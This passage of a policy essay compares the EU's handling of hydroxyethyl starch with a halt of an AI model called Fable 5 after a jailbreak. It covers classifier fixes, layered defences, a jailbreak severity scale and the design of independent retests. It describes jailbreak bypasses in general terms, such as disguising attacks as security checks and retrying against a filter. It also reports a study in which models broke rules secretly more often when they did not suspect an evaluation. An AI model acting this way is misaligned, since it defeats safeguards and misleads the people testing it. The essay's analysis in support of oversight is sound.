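Belgium, the Netherlands and Italy accounted for about 12% of the prescriptions but more than 40% of the violations. Their samples were small, and the Dutch figure comes from a single hospital. But when the makers interviewed staff at other Belgian and Dutch hospitals, the staff described similar violations. Belgian anaesthetists were giving the drug to stop blood pressure falling during caesareans, and one hospital had made an unapproved use part of its standard treatment protocol. Dutch doctors were using it in heart surgery.

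These doctors had all taken the training and followed the dosing rules almost perfectly. This suggests that they knew the instructions but disagreed with some of them, and training could not change their disagreement.

In February 2022, the committee recommended suspension for a third time, and nine members dissented. They pointed out that violations had fallen from 69–77.5% in the earlier studies to 23.9%, and that the measures worked well in some countries. The share of patients with sepsis had also fallen, from 3–4% to about 1%. The majority warned against comparing the studies too closely and noted that violations had become more frequent in Belgium and the Netherlands.

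Both sides were partly right, because the safeguards seem to have worked where doctors accepted the reason for them and failed where the unapproved use was routine. An EU-wide average hides this difference. Even a rate of 1% was serious, because Fresenius Kabi estimated that its products alone went to nearly 680,000 patients a year. If the hospitals in the study were typical, about 6,600 of those patients had sepsis.

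### Suspended in Brussels, still on sale in Germany

Before the vote, the makers offered the committee further measures of the same kind: yearly training with a test, a revised pledge for department heads to sign, and letters telling pharmacists which departments they could supply. The committee doubted that any of them would change what doctors did.

Three days before the vote, the makers proposed that hospitals in the four countries with the most violations enter each patient's details in a database, and that the makers supply only hospitals where fewer than 20% of uses broke the rules. This was the only offer that made supply depend on how doctors used the drug. The committee rejected it because the makers had not shown that it was feasible, hospitals would record each use only afterwards, and paperwork could get in the way of emergency care. It might still have been the best safeguard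 if someone had proposed it in 2018, when there was time to test it.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision* (2022) ordered the suspension on May 24, 2022, almost four years after the national regulators had chosen training instead. For the suspension to be lifted, a maker had to provide robust evidence that the benefits outweighed the risks for a relevant group of patients, along with measures to protect those at greatest risk. Countries could delay the suspension for up to 18 months if they enforced the existing safeguards and the maker immediately stopped supplying any hospital found to be ignoring them.

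Germany deferred the suspension of hydroxyethyl starch (HES) infusion solutions and never carried it out. On November 21, 2023, three days before the 18-month deferral ended, Fresenius Kabi told doctors in *Hydroxyethylstärke (HES)-haltige Infusionslösungen* (2023) that the German regulator, BfArM, considered the conditions met. BfArM confirmed in *Active substance* (2023) that it would not order a suspension of the company's products, and added that B. Braun had given up its licences.

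Fresenius Kabi had met the evidence condition with the two trials regulators had been waiting for since 2013. One found the drug no worse than a salt solution for surgical patients. The other reached the same conclusion for injured patients, but its estimates were too uncertain to rule out a doubling of the risk of death or kidney failure, or a fourfold rise in one analysis. The new protective measures were yearly training with a test, a revised pledge and letters from pharmacists, much like those the EMA committee had judged insufficient the year before.

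BfArM had a reasonable case. German hospitals in the study had followed the rules about 94% of the time, so measures that fail in Belgium may be enough in Germany. But because German hospitals were already doing well without the measures, it is less clear what the measures added.

### How often drug-safety programmes meet their goals

Experience in the US suggests that hydroxyethyl starch is not an isolated case. The FDA can require a company to run a safety programme for a risky drug, such as the patient register that let Tysabri return to the market. In February 2013 the inspector general of the US health department published an audit, *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data To Determine Whether Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies*, which examined companies' own assessments of 49 such programmes and the FDA's reviews of them. The FDA had found that only seven met all their goals.

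Of the other 42, 21 were missing their goals, and the other 21 had uncertain results or had not been evaluated, according to Pharmaceutical Commerce's *The agency is not receiving timely reports from industry sponsors*. Nearly half of the 49 assessments lacked information that the FDA had requested but could not demand. The agency also had not found a reliable way to measure whether the programmes worked.

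In March 2025 the inspector general closed two of the audit's recommendations as implemented: that the FDA seek, though not necessarily obtain, legal power to enforce its assessment plans, and that it review companies' assessments on time. The FDA's draft guidance, *REMS Logic Model* (2024), covers how to plan a programme's assessment while designing the programme. FDA staff now review companies' proposed assessment methods, and the agency strongly recommends that companies ask for feedback before using them. These steps should make it easier to tell whether a programme works, but they don't show that more programmes work.

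### Fable 5: one technique blocked

Anthropic's fix in June 2026 was much quicker than the training programme for hydroxyethyl starch and had better evidence behind it. If officials' aim was to close this bypass, the new classifier achieved it in more than 99% of cases.

The 99% figure does not cover other techniques, however. Someone else might find a different one, as Amazon's researchers did despite all the testing before the release, and a classifier trained on the first may not recognise it.

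Even for the reported technique, 99% is less reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker would have a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The attacker would gain little if the few answers that get through are as vague as Anthropic says, but only people with access to those answers can check.

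Whether the fix, a classifier, served the order's purpose depends on who was right about the bypass. If Anthropic was right that the bypass exposed only routine defensive work, the classifier removed almost no danger and made the model worse at ordinary coding. If officials were right that it gave access to the model's full hacking abilities, blocking one route to them was a weak reason to lift the order. In that case, the stronger reason was CAISI's tests of the safeguards as a whole, which the public knows about mainly from Anthropic's description.

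The extra false alarms may not last. In August Anthropic retrained its separate biology classifier, which had blocked almost every biology question since the launch, and cut blocked requests by about 85%. That is encouraging for programmers waiting for the same improvement, but the biology classifier had started out unusually broad. The retraining also shows how quickly safeguards can change in either direction after a model returns.

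### The case for layers

Accused of blocking only one technique, Anthropic replies that nobody can block them all, so a developer should make attacks harder and limit what a successful one achieves. In this approach, which Anthropic calls "defense in depth", it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, adds classifiers that block answers the model would otherwise have given, and analyses past use for patterns of misuse. That analysis may reveal an attacker who keeps trying to beat the classifiers.

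Suppose each of three layers stops 90% of attacks. If they fail independently, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three. But if the same trick works on all three, such as disguising an attack as a routine security check, far more will succeed. The benefit of layers therefore depends on how different their weaknesses are, and testers can find that out only by attacking the whole system at once.

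The argument also lets a company dismiss any single failure by pointing to the remaining layers. An authority needs some way to tell a failure that matters from one that doesn't.

### A scale for judging jailbreaks

The severity scale that Anthropic proposed in June is meant to separate serious jailbreaks from trivial ones. Two of its criteria, capability gain and breadth, describe what a jailbreak gives an attacker, and the other two, ease of weaponization and discoverability, describe how soon that becomes a problem for everyone else. For example, a technique that works on the first try scores higher than one that needs skilled prompting and many retries. A popular prompt on a hacking forum that made a model write simple password-guessing scripts would be easy to find and work at once. But free tools do the same job, so there would be little reason to halt the model. A technique that let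 an expert break into power grids would be far more worrying, even if only one laboratory knew it.

The scores can change quickly. A secret technique becomes easy to discover once someone posts it, and the capability gain shrinks whenever a rival releases an equally good model. An authority that relied on the scale would have to keep rescoring and decide whose tests to trust, because developers benefit from low scores.

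The scale Anthropic presented on June 30 was a proposal, with no rule for combining the four scores and no level that would justify a halt. Anthropic called it a work in progress and expected to publish more details soon. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that criminals were already using to cripple a power grid or banks, Anthropic said it would begin deploying preliminary safeguards as soon as it had confirmed the severity. It was also setting up a team to monitor reports around the clock and a programme to collect jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform through which researchers report security flaws.

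The scale rates the jailbreak, not the quality of the fix, so the score alone would not show that a developer had fixed a high-scoring jailbreak badly.

### How much a passed test is worth

The value of a test depends on how often bad fixes pass it. Suppose companies submit 100 fixes and 30 of them don't work. If the test passes all 70 good fixes and half of the bad ones, 15 of the 85 fixes that pass, or 18%, are faulty. If a better test passes all the good fixes but only a tenth of the bad ones, 3 of the 73 that pass, or 4%, are faulty.

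Letting a company resubmit the same bad fix weakens the test. Suppose 30% of fixes are bad, good fixes always pass, and a bad fix has an even chance of passing on each attempt. If companies get three attempts, 87.5% of the bad fixes will pass, and 27% of all the fixes that pass will be bad. Testers should therefore insist on knowing what the company has changed before they test a fix again.

A second test by a different team helps even if it is no more accurate than the first. If each test wrongly passes half of the bad fixes, and the teams make their mistakes independently, only a quarter of the bad fixes pass both. The share of bad fixes among those that pass then falls from 18% to about 10%.

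Judging a remedy by a test assumes that the product behaves the same in the test as in use, which is not always true. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the exhaust on the road.

AI models can also recognise tests without being programmed to. In 2025, OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research studied models in situations where they could secretly break rules. The models' written reasoning often showed that they suspected an evaluation. They secretly broke fewer rules when the researchers increased that suspicion, and more when the researchers reduced it. A good test result may therefore overstate how well a model behaves when it thinks nobody is checking.

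This matters most when officials halt a model for its own conduct, as they might have done after the Hugging Face break-in, and less for a classifier that only sorts requests. With a classifier, the simpler danger is that the developer trains it on examples much like the test, so that it scores well without getting much better at stopping attacks.

### Writing a better lifting condition

A better condition for Fable 5 might have let Anthropic restore the model to everyone once it passed a test run by a team it did not choose. The team would spend 500 hours trying to get attack code out of the model, using software flaws that Anthropic had not seen. Anthropic would pass if the team obtained nothing that freely available models could not write. The team would repeat the test after 30 days and after any major change to the safeguards. If Anthropic failed, Fable 5 would have to stop answering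 security-related coding requests within a day, and Anthropic would have to pass again before the model could resume answering them.

The condition specifies a result and leaves the method to the company. Regulators of hydroxyethyl starch instead specified methods, requiring training and accreditation, and hospitals could meet every requirement while still giving the drug to patients with sepsis. Checking a result takes longer than checking that a new classifier has been installed, but ten testers could put in 500 hours in little more than a week, well within the 18-day halt. The condition also does not require perfection, because it limits the testing effort and compares the model with what attackers can already use.

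The company does not know the test in advance, so it cannot train for it. But outsiders don't have to take every measurement themselves. The makers of hydroxyethyl starch sponsored the study that led to their product's suspension. They could not easily soften the result, because the committee had agreed beforehand what counted as a violation and judged the findings itself.

The second round of testing exists because a test of any length can miss something, as the thousands of hours of testing before Fable 5's release did, and because safeguards change. The repeat study of hydroxyethyl starch served its purpose, but slowly. The makers delivered the first version of their final report in February 2021, more than two and a half years after the remedy was agreed, and the suspension came 15 months after that. An AI model may have had several successors by then, so its second round has to come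 within weeks.

Finally, the condition specifies what happens if the fix fails. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls, and Indonesia's ministry threatened to block Grok again, but neither said what result would lead them to do so. An authority is more likely to carry out a limited threat, because cutting off one function or one hospital is much easier to justify than taking a product away from everybody. A failed retest would also be new evidence, so the second halt would not simply repeat the first order.

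The regulators of hydroxyethyl starch combined two decisions. The safety committee asked whether the safeguards would work, while the national group also considered how much some countries needed the drug. Need can be a good reason to accept a risk, but it doesn't make a safeguard more effective. A testing body should publish its view of the fix before officials decide whether the country can wait for a better one.

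### Who could do the testing

CAISI is the obvious candidate in the United States, but it is part of the department that ordered the halt and negotiated the return. Department officials might welcome a favourable result if they want a quick end to an embarrassing halt, or an unfavourable one if they hold a grudge. Britain's AI Security Institute has similar skills and is more independent, but it has no role in an American order.

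Other companies are good at finding flaws, as Amazon showed, but many of them are investors, customers or competitors of the company they would be testing. Independent researchers have fewer conflicts of interest, and a programme like the one on HackerOne can draw on many more of them than any agency employs. But Anthropic reviews what they submit, so an authority would need to receive the reports at the same time as Anthropic.

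Outside auditors will soon be available too. According to Reuters, the White House said on December 3, 2026, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had voluntarily agreed to hire them by the end of the month and to set up internal safety teams. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the auditors will start work before the standards they are supposed to check against are settled.

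Auditors could still fill a gap. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 developers and gave seven of them zero for involving internal auditors. Only Anthropic described in detail a role like that of an executive in charge of risk. Auditors can establish whether a company does what it promised, for example whether someone is reading jailbreak reports overnight. Jailbreaking a model takes different skills, and an auditor without them could certify that a company had installed a classifier without learning whether it worked.

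The auditors also depend on the company, which chooses and pays them, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose the client. When it orders a halt, an authority could choose the auditor and testers itself and bill the company.
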